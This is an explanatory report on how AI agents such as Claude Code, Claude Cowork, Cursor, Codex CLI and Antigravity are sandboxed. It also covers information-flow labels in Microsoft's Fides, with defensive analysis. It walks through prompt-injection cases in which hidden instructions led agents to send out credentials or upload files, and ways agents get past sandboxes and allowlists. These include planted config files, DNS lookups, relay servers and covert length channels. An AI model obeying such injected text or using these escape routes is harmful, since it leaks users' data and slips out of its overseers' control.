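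The closest figures for how often people would click a link in a summary come from ordinary phishing emails. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), 54 per cent of recipients clicked a link in personalised emails written by AI, compared with 12 per cent in the control group. The rate for summaries could be higher, because people may trust their own assistant more than a stranger, or lower, if a security alert looks out of place in a summary.

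A company may lose data even if the rate is low. If each reader clicks with probability p, and n people read poisoned summaries and decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 20 readers, the chance that at least one follows the link is 92 per cent at the control group's rate of 12 per cent, and 33 per cent if the rate is only 2 per cent. Inactive links would probably reduce the rate, because readers would have to copy the address, but are unlikely to reduce it to zero.

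Warning the owner about every summary could cause approval fatigue, which is also a problem with coding agents. The results from Li and colleagues suggest making checks easier instead. The briefing program could show the original email beside each summary item and reveal any hidden text. The owner could then see that a warning about her password came from a stranger rather than from Google. If she was still worried, she could open her account settings from her own bookmark rather than use an address or phone number from the summary.

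## A workspace folder and a closed network: Claude Code and Claude Cowork

An agent that writes software needs more than an inert screen for its output, because it has to edit a project's files and run programs to check its work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes two agents that work directly on a user's files: Claude Code for programmers and Claude Cowork for general office work. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) explains how the company restricts these agents and describes several cases in which the restrictions failed.

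### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally relied on its user for protection. It could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, using the network or running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Users approved about 93 per cent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's usage data. The company concluded that people paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them, an effect known as approval fatigue.

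The high approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless, because most of a coding agent's requests are harmless and a careful user would also approve most of them. We would need to know how many dangerous requests users approved, and Anthropic does not report this. Experienced users automatically approve actions about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to have stopped checking every step and started watching for signs of trouble. Anthropic considers this unreliable too, because the signs become harder to spot as the agent's commands grow more complex.

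Anthropic also offers an "auto mode", in which a second AI model decides which actions to approve. It blocks only about 0.4 per cent of harmless commands, but it misses about 17 per cent of actions in which Claude goes beyond what the user wanted. If the misses are independent, an agent that tries four such actions has about a 53 per cent chance (1 − 0.83⁴) of getting at least one through.

### The Claude Code sandbox

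In October 2025, Anthropic introduced a sandbox that needs far fewer decisions from the user. The operating system applies three rules to each shell command that runs inside it:

- The command may read almost any file on the computer.
- It may write only to the workspace, which is the project's folder, and to a folder for temporary files.
- It may not use the network, except to reach sites that the user has allowed.

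These limits hold whatever the model intends, so Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without asking. Permission prompts fell by 84 per cent in Anthropic's internal use, according to its launch post. This figure measures convenience rather than security, although users may read the remaining prompts more carefully.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why the sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. A hijacked agent with open network access could send out the keys a programmer uses to log in to other computers. If it could write anywhere, it could alter a program that runs outside the sandbox and use that program to reach the network. For the same reason, the sandbox blocks changes to some files inside the workspace, including the settings from which Claude Code loads its permissions.

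The agent reads back what it writes to the workspace, so the workspace is not a write-only sink. A coding agent has to work this way because it writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and corrects the mistake. But if an injected instruction reaches a project file, the agent can also read it in a later session. Anthropic lists workspaces among the places where injections may persist.

A sandboxed command has no direct route to the network. It sends its requests to a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the requested server's name against an allowlist. The list starts empty, and by default Claude Code asks the user when a command needs a new site. Approval fatigue can still cause harm, because a user who carelessly chooses "don't ask again" keeps that site open in future sessions. A stricter setting refuses every site not already on the list.

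These limits block some useful work. Most database software does not use the proxy, so it cannot connect even to an approved server. Docker, a common tool for running programs in isolated containers, does not work in the sandbox. The user can exempt such a tool, but it then runs with the user's full access.

### What stays outside the sandbox

According to Anthropic's current documentation, the sandbox is off by default and applies only to shell commands. Claude's tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. An agent with an empty allowlist may therefore still be able to send out private data by including it in the address of a page it fetches.

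Two other defaults favour convenience. If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, usually with the approval of the user or of auto mode's second model. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it. Users and administrators can turn off both behaviours. They can also run all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine, which puts all its tools behind one boundary. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends this kind of boundary for agents that work unattended.

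Sandboxed commands have broad permission to read, so they can open files that hold passwords and keys unless the user forbids it. Anthropic offers a safer option called "masking", in which the command receives only a placeholder and the proxy substitutes the real credential in requests to approved servers. A hijacked program can still misuse the credential at those servers but cannot copy it.

Files in a downloaded project can do harm before any of these limits apply. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in which Claude Code acted on material from such a project before asking whether the user trusted the folder. In one case, the project's settings file could run a command chosen by an attacker. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it reads such settings.

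### An instruction from the user

In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a hostile prompt. The prompt came in an email that looked like an ordinary request for help. The prompt told Claude, among routine setup steps, to read the employee's credentials for a cloud service and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

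All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result does not show how often such tricks work in general. It is still far worse than Claude's results against ordinary prompt injection. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6 per cent of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts.

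The difference probably comes from who gave the instruction. Developers can train a model to distrust commands in a web page or an email, but it has to follow its user's requests to be useful. Here the user had given the instruction without realising what it contained. Anthropic argues that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. An approval prompt would have been a weak safeguard, since it would have gone to the employee whom the researcher had just deceived.

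Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have stopped the theft. A network rule could have blocked the outgoing request, and a file rule could have blocked access to the credentials. Such limits also help against ordinary prompt injection. If the benchmark's 0.1 per cent attack success rate held in practice, an attacker who sent one email to 100,000 agents would succeed with about 100 of them.

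After the exercise, staff shared the prompt that had worked in Slack, the company's internal chat, until someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's own agents read Slack. The discussion had become a new source of hostile instructions for those agents. Anthropic added a unique marker to the conversation so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Cowork's virtual machine

Someone who can't read shell commands can't judge whether to approve one, so Anthropic gave Cowork a boundary that doesn't depend on the user's judgement. Its first version ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The user chose a workspace folder, and Cowork mounted it so that it appeared inside the virtual machine while its files stayed on the user's disk. Passwords stayed outside the virtual machine. No program was authorized to let a command out of the virtual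 machine, whereas a tired user of Claude Code can approve one that runs outside the sandbox.

In this version, Cowork could not even explain the problem if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop, the program that passes messages between the user, the model and its tools, back to the user's system. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* explains that the loop also reads and writes files there, while shell commands and code written by Claude still run in the virtual machine. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal. That is reasonable for code, but the application's own permission rules now have to keep the file tools inside the chosen folder.

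Each folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. The owner of the small firm could save copies of her emails in a folder that Cowork can only read, and have it write its briefings to a folder where it cannot delete anything. Cowork could not then follow an injected instruction to delete her old briefings, although it might still replace their text.

The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that in July 2026 researchers at Accomplish AI got out of the virtual machine and read files across a Mac. The virtual machine had access to far more of the disk than the chosen folder, although Anthropic had written in May that nothing else on the computer was visible. A later version of Cowork runs tasks on Anthropic's computers by default, which avoids this route to the user's disk, but her working files then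 leave her laptop.

Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, had praised Anthropic's May account because sandbox makers rarely document their products well enough for outsiders to judge how far to trust them. The July finding is a reason to test the claims in such documentation as well as read them. Cowork's isolation also shuts out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers. Anthropic is now testing a way to run that software inside the virtual machine.

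### A leak through Anthropic's own service

Cowork needs Claude, which runs on Anthropic's servers, so the virtual machine's allowlist had to include Anthropic's address. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, the company that had found the Superhuman flaw showed that data could leave through this address.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a test in which the user gave Cowork a document containing hidden instructions and the attacker's API key, a password that identifies a customer's account to a service. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's confidential files to the attacker's account in Anthropic's file storage. Cowork never asked for approval.

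PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a small model, but a similar attack also worked on Claude Opus 4.5, which resists injections better. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the weakness in Claude's chat product. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged his report but not fixed the problem. Anthropic warned Cowork users to watch for suspicious actions, advice that Willison called unfair to non-programmers.

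The network filter had worked as designed. Let D be the set of approved servers and r a request. The filter's rule was

allow(r) if and only if server(r) ∈ D.

Anthropic's server was in D, so the filter allowed the upload. The rule could not distinguish the user's account from the attacker's, because both were on the same server. The owner's file-sync program had a similar problem, because the safety of an upload depended on who could open the receiving account.

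Anthropic's fix adds a proxy that inspects traffic to its own service. When Cowork starts a session, it gives the virtual machine a temporary credential, k. For requests to Anthropic, the rule is now

allow(r) if and only if server(r) ∈ D and credential(r) = k.

| Request | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Call to Claude with the session's credential | allowed | allowed |
| Upload to Anthropic with an attacker's key | allowed | refused |
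| Connection to a server that is not on the list | refused | refused |

The proxy also rejects requests for Anthropic's server to fetch something from elsewhere, which would otherwise let the server act as a relay. It runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish an upload with a stolen or planted key from any other customer's upload. But because it runs there, anyone who takes full control of the virtual machine, as the researchers did in July, might be able to bypass it.

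Anthropic used to think of an allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now describes each entry as a "capability grant", which permits everything an agent can do at that address. A programmer who allows github.com so that an agent can download code may also be allowing it to upload files to a stranger's account. In the cloud version of Claude Code, a proxy confirms that the agent is sending code only to the part of the project that the user configured, and only then adds the real credential. This is safer than checking only the address, but someone has to write and maintain such a check for every service the agent uses.

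Cowork's network allowlist does not cover its web search, its page-fetching tool or its connectors to other services. The fetching tool can open only search results and addresses that the user has shared, which leaves the same gap as ChatGPT's list of known addresses. An administrator who wants a closed network therefore also has to turn off search, connectors and browser access.

### Other ways past an allowlist

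An approved server can pass data on even if it has no feature for doing so. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports a flaw of this kind in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used service for running code in isolation. Researchers at the security startup AIR, who published the flaw in October 2026, found that an agent could send an approved server a specially made digital certificate, the document computers use to prove their identity. When the server checked the certificate, it contacted a second server under the attacker's control and sent data to it.

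The sandbox never contacted the attacker's server, so all the traffic its filter checked was permitted. AIR found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, but could not rule it out. Niv Hoffman, AIR's co-founder, said Vercel needed time because it was not yet clear how to fix the flaw. In EchoLeak, the relay was a Teams service for fetching web addresses, and a careful reviewer might have removed it from the list. A reviewer would be much less likely to consider certificate checking, which is a routine background task.

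Vercel had already worked on securing its network boundary. Its *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, published two months earlier, describes a firewall that can examine a request's details as well as the server's name, and that keeps credentials outside the sandbox. The company had also offered rewards of up to $50,000 for ways around its defences, including the firewall, in a contest due to close by 1 September. Hoffman said the flaw appeared to be an old one.

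Other allowlists have failed because of how the filter worked:

- **Name lookups.** VPN Central's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration* describes a sandbox from Amazon Web Services that blocked most connections but still let programs look up server names, the same route that Claude Code's network diagnostic had left open. Amazon changed its documentation to make this clear and recommended another mode to customers who need stricter isolation. Vercel's firewall does filter these lookups.
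- **False names.** Claude Code's proxy normally relies on the server name that a program gives it and does not look inside encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that a program may be able to name an approved server while reaching a different one. A proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic gives stronger protection, but it can then read everything that passes through it.
- **Faulty code.** VPN Central's *Claude Code sandbox bypass could expose credentials and source code* reports two separate flaws in how earlier versions of Claude Code enforced the allowlist. Anthropic said its own team had found and fixed the more recent one before the outside researcher reported it.

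Anthropic observes that the established parts of its systems, such as the software that runs virtual machines, have generally held up, while its own newer additions have failed. The Cowork proxy fits this pattern, but the July escape fits it less well because it relied partly on a flaw in Linux, one of the most heavily tested operating systems.

### The model as a network connection

An empty allowlist does not stop data from leaving if the model runs elsewhere. When Claude Code reads a file, it sends the contents to Anthropic or another company that hosts the model, even in a sandbox. A "local" session in Cowork does the same, because only the tools run on the user's computer. By the strict definition, neither product meets the locality condition.

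As with Lockdown Mode, the user has to trust the provider with this data, and the provider can change its rules for keeping it. In June 2026, PromptArmor noted that Anthropic would keep all prompts and outputs of its new Fable model for 30 days, even for customers whose contracts had promised it would keep nothing.

Encryption hides the content of this traffic from everyone else, but not its size or timing. *Whisper Leak* (2025), a paper from Microsoft, shows that size and timing can reveal a conversation's topic. Chat services usually stream an answer, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Encryption changes the text but barely changes its length. Someone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider or the operator of a public wireless network, can therefore see the size of each packet and the time between packets.

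The attacker collects such sequences for questions on a chosen topic and for unrelated questions, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier identifies the topic without recovering the words. Earlier attacks used the lengths of individual tokens, or delays caused by techniques that speed up a model's answers. *Whisper Leak* combines sizes and timing, and works even when the provider sends several tokens together.

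Microsoft's researchers tested 28 models. Their classifiers often scored above 98 per cent on a measure that combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that really are about the topic, and recall, the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier finds. A real observer would face a harder task, because almost all the traffic would be about something else. With 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic,

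precision = r / (r + 10,000 f),

where r is the recall and f is the share of unrelated conversations that the classifier flags by mistake. If r is 10 per cent, even one mistake in every 100,000 unrelated conversations reduces precision to 50 per cent. At this ratio, the researchers still reached 100 per cent precision for many models while finding 5 to 20 per cent of the target conversations. An observer would miss most people who discussed the topic, but could be fairly sure about those it found. The tests used ordinary chat answers, so the figures may not apply to agents, whose traffic mixes many requests and the contents of files.

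The paper evaluates three countermeasures:

| Countermeasure | What it hides | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random padding | The exact length of each piece of text | More data to send |
| Sending tokens in larger groups | The length and timing of single tokens | Text appears less smoothly |
| Inserting dummy packets | The real sequence of sizes and gaps | More data to send |

Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral have since added random padding to their streamed answers. A program can also wait for the complete answer, so that an observer sees only its total size and the delay. This would suit the morning briefing, since nobody is watching it appear. To hide the size and delay too, the provider would have to make every answer as large and as slow as the longest one it allows. That would be a version of Lampson's enforcement rule,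 but it would add traffic and make most answers slower.

A hijacked agent might also use this traffic as a covert channel by varying the length of its answers. If an observer could distinguish 1,024 lengths, each answer would leak as much as a choice among 1,024 web pages. The attacker would need a successful injection and a position on the network path, which is much harder to get than an email address. Random padding would add noise and slow the channel further.

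Running the model on the user's own computer removes both the provider and the encrypted conversation with it:

| Arrangement | What the model's provider receives | What a network observer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Remote model | Prompts and the files the agent reads | Possibly the topic, from sizes and timing |
| Local model whose tools can use the internet | Nothing | Which sites the tools contact, and when |
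| Local model behind an inward diode | Nothing | What the user sends in, but nothing about the agent's output |

In the middle arrangement, a hijacked agent can still leak data through its tools, so the allowlist matters as much as before. The owner could not run Claude in either local arrangement because Anthropic does not release its models' weights. She would need a model whose weights she can download and hardware powerful enough to run it.

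## Output files that other programs run: seven flaws in coding agents

An agent with a local model and no network connection still writes files, and other programs on the same computer may run them. In July 2026, the security company Pillar Security published seven ways to get past the limits on four coding agents. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes a recurring pattern in which the agent stays inside its sandbox and writes a file it is allowed to write. A program outside the sandbox later runs the file, or takes settings from it, with all of the user's permissions.

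Pillar tested Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent; Codex CLI, the command-line version of OpenAI's Codex; and two Google products, Gemini CLI and the code editor Antigravity. One of the Cursor flaws involved the interpreter, the program that runs Python code, which many Python projects keep a copy of in their own folder. *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that when someone opened a project, Cursor's Python extension started each interpreter in it to learn its version. The agent could write to the project folder, so a hijacked agent could replace an interpreter with another program. The extension, which ran outside the sandbox, would then start that program.

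The instruction to do this could come from a README file, the introductory notes that accompany most software projects. The user would see only an agent writing files, as coding agents normally do.

| Tool | File or service | What trusted it | Fits the pattern? | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Python interpreter in the project | Python extension | yes | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git settings in an unusual place | Git extension | yes | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
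| Cursor | Settings for commands that run when the agent finishes | Cursor's own automation | yes | Fixed in version 3.0.0, severity 8.5 out of 10 |
| Antigravity | Task file for the editor | The editor's task runner | yes | Google lowered the severity |
| Codex CLI | Git settings | Git | partly | Fixed in version 0.95.0, severity 8.6, bounty paid |
| Cursor, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI | Docker, a background service | The service accepted the agent's requests | no | Cursor fixed it; OpenAI and Google did not treat it as a vulnerability |
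| Antigravity | An application that the agent built | The macOS program launcher | no | Google lowered the severity |

### The exceptions

Cohen and colleagues write that the pattern held "in almost every case", but only four of the seven findings fit it fully. The Codex flaw fits in part. Codex had a list of commands classed as harmless, which it ran outside the sandbox without asking the user. One was a command in Git, a program that records changes to a project's files. It normally displays a past change, but it has an option that writes to a file. In *GitPwned*, Fogel (2026) used that option to alter Git's settings. This step departs from the pattern because the agent's command was already outside the sandbox when it wrote the file. The rest of the attack followed the pattern, because Git then ran the attacker's program when the user next compared versions of the code.

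Docker Desktop relies on a background service with broad access to the disk. *One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) showed that an agent with network access could ask this service to do what the sandbox forbade, and so read and change files throughout the user's home folder. The agent did not need to leave a file for another program to run.

Three development teams responded differently to nearly the same report. Cursor rated the flaw high severity and fixed it. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but classed it as informational because its current permission rules block the connection unless the user allows it. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already covered the risk. Pillar's summary lists the Docker flaw simply as fixed, and Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* repeats this,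 but Lisichkin's detailed account records a fix only from Cursor.

In the remaining exception, Antigravity's sandbox allowed everything its rules did not specifically forbid, as Lisichkin (2026) explains in *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt*. The agent could build an application and get macOS to launch it outside the sandbox. Although the agent wrote files, it requested the launch itself instead of leaving the files for another program to find.

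### Does the user have to trust a malicious project?

Google lowered the severity of both Antigravity findings because an attack would require social engineering or a user who trusted a project containing hidden instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch either flaw. Pillar replied, in the outlet's paraphrase, that trusting a poisoned project is exactly the everyday risk these agents introduce.

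Google's objection is stronger for the permissive sandbox than for the task-file attack. The sandbox attack works only if the user has switched off Secure Mode, which is on by default, and lets the agent run every command without approval. *A time bomb in .vscode* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that the task-file attack bypassed Secure Mode. After the agent had written the file, the user only had to restart the editor and reopen the project, which developers do routinely.

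A developer who trusts a project also may not have judged everything the agent will read while working on it. The hostile text may be in a package the project uses or in outside documentation. Files can also change after the developer decides to trust the project. In 2025, Check Point Research described a flaw in Codex CLI in which approval applied to a settings file's location, not its contents. Someone could later replace a harmless entry with a harmful command, and Codex would not prompt for approval again.

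The agent may refuse the hostile instruction. When Fogel reported the Git flaw, Bugcrowd, which screened the report for OpenAI, could not reproduce it at first because the model refused. Fogel answered that a model might refuse nine times and comply on the tenth. OpenAI accepted the report and released a fix 28 days after Fogel submitted it.

Pillar sells software that monitors how other programs use agent-written files, so it benefits if customers consider the risk serious. Its evidence comes from demonstrations, most of which opened the computer's calculator, and does not show how often criminals use these methods. But the flaws are well documented. The US government's National Vulnerability Database confirms in *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* that Cursor could run commands from a project's settings file without dedicated approval. In *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind*, Kalendarov,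 Zamir and Beber found similar recurring weaknesses in five tools, including Claude Code and GitHub Copilot.

### The most powerful later reader

A sink is only as local as its most powerful later reader. Let P(x) be the set of things that program x can do, such as change files elsewhere, run commands or use the network. Let t₁, t₂ and so on be the programs that trust a file f, in the sense of the reader condition. An agent that can write f may gain the use of anything in

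P(agent) ∪ P(t₁) ∪ P(t₂) ∪ …

If one of these programs writes a file that another program trusts, the second program also joins the list, and this repeats until there are no more programs to add. In the Python case, the only write access in P(agent) is to the project and a few temporary folders, but the extension can do whatever the user can, so adding it to the list cancels the sandbox's limits. The formula gives an upper bound, since a program that only copies f to a server lets the agent send data but not run commands.

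In the Biba integrity model, the agent's output is untrusted, and a trusted program should not read it. The sandbox restricts the agent that writes the file, but no corresponding rule applies to the extension that reads it.

A program that reads an agent's output may run under a different account with more permissions. Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026), in *CVE-2026-35603*, found that Claude Code, Cursor, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all trusted a settings folder on Windows that any ordinary user could write to. Someone with few permissions could leave a file there, and an administrator's agent would later run the commands in it. An agent able to write to such a folder could pass commands to an administrator's agent in the same way.

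**Synced folders.** The owner's file-sync program, which could leak her mail, can also carry harmful files to her other computers. If she keeps a software project in a synced folder, an agent on the laptop can write a file that an editor on her desktop later runs. The desktop may have no sandbox, because she never uses an agent there. Syncing usually works both ways, so edits that a colleague makes in a shared folder also reach the laptop. If the agent can read that folder, the folder is a source as well as a sink.

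**Automatic backups.** A backup program often copies more than a sync program does, because it is meant to save everything. If the copies go to an online service, the agent's output leaves the laptop without a release step. Encryption keeps the contents private if only the owner has the key. Even an encrypted backup may keep a harmful file after she has deleted it, and restoring the project months later would put the file back where her editor looks for it. She could exclude the briefing folder from the backup, but then she could not recover old briefings that the agent had overwritten. Backing up to a disk that she connects only for that purpose would let her keep the copies without sending them to an online service.

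A build system turns source code into a finished program and usually runs tests on it. Many companies' servers do this whenever a developer submits a change, and some of these servers hold the keys needed to publish the result. Check Point Research warned that if such a server runs Codex on submitted code, an attack could spread from one developer's computer into the finished software and its later deployments.

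No restriction on files can make a build system harmless, because it exists to run what the agent has written. It needs its own sandbox with no publishing keys, and a separate release step for the finished program. Cohen and colleagues point out that a build server can at least log what it runs. On a developer's laptop, an editor may pick up a new file within microseconds, and by default nothing records this.

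### Memory that outlives a session

Notes that an agent saves in an offline session can leak in a later session with web access, as with ChatGPT's memory in Lockdown Mode. Suppose the briefing agent works offline on Monday and saves a client's confidential offer, along with an injected instruction to include the offer in any web search about that client. On Tuesday the owner uses the same agent, now with web access, to find a restaurant near the client's office. Someone who checked each session separately would miss the leak through the memory file, because they would see no route out on Monday and no private files on Tuesday.

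The notes should keep the labels of whatever influenced them, in this case private and untrusted. Any session that loads them must then run without a network connection. This protects the offer, but after one private item enters the file, every session that uses the memory must run offline.

The owner would lose less with two memory files. Sessions with web access would use a public memory. Offline sessions could read that memory but would write only to a private one, which sessions with web access could not open. Information could flow from public to private but not back. The agent would still remember a client's details when writing tomorrow's briefing, but not when searching the web.

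Using two files does not stop an injected instruction from surviving in the private memory and distorting every later briefing. Starting each session with an empty memory, as Lampson required, solves that problem but makes the memory useless. A compromise is to start each session from a copy that the owner has read, and to save new notes separately until she approves them.

### Testing the safeguards

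The simplest safeguard is an output folder outside every project that no program scans. It would have stopped all four attacks that fit Pillar's pattern, since each depended on a file inside an open project. An output folder within the project would not be enough, because Cursor's Python extension searched two levels of folders and recognised an interpreter by the files around it, whatever the folder was called.

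Claude Cowork lets users set up a separate output folder by choosing which folders it may change. A coding agent has to edit the project, but it could work on a separate copy, and the user could then transfer the changes she has checked. This adds a release step to every piece of work.

Limiting the agent to certain **file types** helps only if the rule also covers names. Many settings files are plain text, so a "text only" rule would allow them, and they become dangerous because a program looks for files with those names. The briefing agent could be limited to creating files named "briefing" with a date and the ending ".txt", but a rule that strict would not work for a coding agent, because software projects need programs and settings files. Pillar's posts do not describe any of the four tools as limiting file types in this way. Such a limit also would not protect against a second agent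 that reads the text and follows it.

Several products instead **block writes to configuration paths**. *Configuration-Based Sandbox Escape* (2026) reports that Codex CLI keeps Git's folder and two folders of agent settings read-only, even inside a project the agent may otherwise change. Claude Code's sandbox protects some of its own settings, as described earlier.

It is hard to know which paths to close. Cursor blocked changes to Git's settings at their usual location, but Cohen (2026) showed in *Git directories do not have to be called .git* that Git can keep those settings in a folder with another name. Antigravity protected several files in the editor's settings folder but not the task file. Closing a path also restricts only what runs inside the sandbox. The Git command in Fogel's attack ran outside it, so a read-only rule in the sandbox would not have applied.

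Lisichkin considers a list of permitted files better than a list of forbidden ones, but argues that neither removes the vulnerability while a program outside the sandbox trusts what the agent writes. This is right for coding agents, because even the ordinary source code they write will eventually run. It is too pessimistic for the briefing agent, which needs to create only one kind of file in one folder. The owner can make sure that nothing runs or forwards that file.

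**Marks of origin** are attached to the file itself, so they work without anyone having to predict its name. macOS marks files that a sandboxed program creates, and its launcher refuses to start an application with that mark. The Antigravity attack got around this by building the application on a type of file system that cannot store the mark. Apple had restricted an earlier version of the method in 2023, but Antigravity's permissive rules still allowed the operations the attack needed.

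This protection fails when the mark is missing, because the launcher treats an unmarked file as safe. A safer design would mark the files a user has approved and refuse to run anything else, but every program that runs files would have to check them. Lisichkin demonstrated the Python flaw on macOS too, so the existing mark apparently did not prevent an extension from starting the altered interpreter directly. Cohen and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish files created by the user, the project and the agent. Pillar's product records where a file came from and which program ran it. This helps investigators but does not by itself stop the file from running.

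**Review before use** can fail if harmful code runs before or during the review. In Fogel's Codex attack, the harmful program ran when the user asked Git to show what had changed, which is how many developers review an agent's work. In Cursor, the altered interpreter could run as soon as the extension noticed a new Python environment, before anyone had looked at it. A reviewer therefore needs the files in a place that no program scans, and a viewer that ignores the project's settings. A plain text viewer is enough for a briefing. Large code changes take much longer to check, and a reader may miss one harmful line among thousands.

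Reviewing only the files that can start commands would reduce the work. Cursor accepted settings written for Claude Code, including "hooks", which are commands that run automatically at set points, such as when the agent finishes its turn. *The hook was already in the workspace* (Cohen, 2026) proposes that Cursor ask for approval before running a hook from a project, and show the command and the file it came from. Experience with approval fatigue suggests this would work only if such requests were rare.

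Cohen's stronger proposal is to run hooks in the same sandbox as the agent's other commands. In the formula above, P(hook) would then add nothing to P(agent), so the agent would gain nothing by writing one. However, legitimate hooks could no longer use the network or change files outside the project.

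## Labels instead of a fixed rule: Microsoft's Fides planner

The briefing agent can keep all its output in one folder, but an agent that answers mail or arranges meetings has to send some of it elsewhere. Whether an email is safe to send depends on what the agent read before writing it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a Microsoft research system that uses labels to determine whether each tool call is safe.

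Fides is a planner that, at each step, sends the conversation to the language model, runs a tool the model has requested, or gives the user a final answer. The model can only request tool calls. Ordinary code checks the labels and either runs or refuses each call, so a hijacked model cannot send a stolen file by itself.

### Labels on everything the agent reads

Each tool result has two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label can be a list of the people who may read the result. A public web page is untrusted, and anyone may read it. Only an email's sender and recipients may read it. The user's request is trusted.

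When the model combines two items, x and y, the result is untrusted if either item is, and its readers are

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

Suppose the owner of the small firm wants a summary of emails from two clients, Ana and Ben. Ana's email has the readers {owner, Ana} and Ben's has {owner, Ben}, so only the owner may read the summary. The labels therefore impose much the same rule as the local folder on a briefing that covers many correspondents. But a reply based only on Ana's emails keeps the readers {owner, Ana}, so the agent could send it to her, whereas a fixed ban on outgoing mail would block it.

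In the simplest version of the design, the whole conversation has one label, which the planner combines with the label of each new result. Once the agent reads one untrusted web page, everything the model writes for the rest of the conversation is labeled untrusted.

### Two checks before each tool call

The planner can apply two policies before it runs a tool:

1. **Trusted action.** An action with consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the model requested it in a trusted conversation and its details are trusted too.
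2. **Permitted flow.** A tool may send data only to people who are already allowed to read it. If S is the data's list of readers and R is the set of recipients, this policy requires R ⊆ S.

In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails tells the agent to send the top message in the mailbox to an attacker. The permitted-flow policy blocks this because the attacker is not allowed to read that message. The policy would still let the injection distort the summary, provided the manager may read the emails. The trusted-action policy blocks both the message to the attacker and the summary the user asked for, because the conversation contains a stranger's text.

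Fides does not normally check answers to the user, and Costa and colleagues treat these answers as having no consequences. This is reasonable only if displaying an answer has no side effects. Copilot's chat window did not meet that condition before Microsoft fixed EchoLeak.

### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

Under the trusted-action policy, one email can disable an agent's most useful tools. Fides avoids much of this loss by keeping untrusted text out of the conversation. When a tool result has a more restrictive label than the conversation, Fides stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. It can do this field by field, so the model might see when an email arrived but not its subject or body.

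The model can pass a variable to another tool without reading its contents. To send three emails to a colleague on Slack, for example, the model requests the emails, receives a variable name and puts that name in the Slack message. Fides replaces the name with the emails' text just before sending the message. The emails don't influence the choice of tool or recipient, so a policy can require both to be trusted while allowing an untrusted message.

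If the user wants a summary instead, some model has to read the emails. Fides uses a quarantined model to read them, which has no tools and puts its answer in a new variable. Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the "Dual LLM" pattern. A hostile email can still make the quarantined model return an empty or false summary, but it cannot change where the summary goes.

For some tasks, the planner's own model needs information from the emails. It can use a tool called "inspect" to read a variable's contents, and the conversation then takes on that variable's label.

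### Finding a meeting request

Costa and colleagues give an example of such a task. The user asks the agent to read the top three emails, check whether any of them requests a meeting and, if so, create a calendar event. The agent cannot decide whether to use the calendar without some information about the emails.

| Step | What the planner does | What its model sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the three emails | A variable name |
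| 2 | Asks the quarantined model whether any email requests a meeting, accepting only yes or no | A second variable name |
| 3 | Inspects the answer | "Yes" |
| 4 | Asks the quarantined model for the event's details in a fixed format | A third variable name |
| 5 | Creates the event from the third variable | The calendar tool's result |

After step 3, the conversation contains only one bit of untrusted information. Fides's labels can also record whether an item is a yes-or-no answer, a choice from a list, or free text. A policy can then let the agent act on an untrusted yes-or-no answer but not on untrusted free text. The planner enforces the format while the quarantined model is writing, so an injection cannot make that model return a sentence instead of a yes or no.

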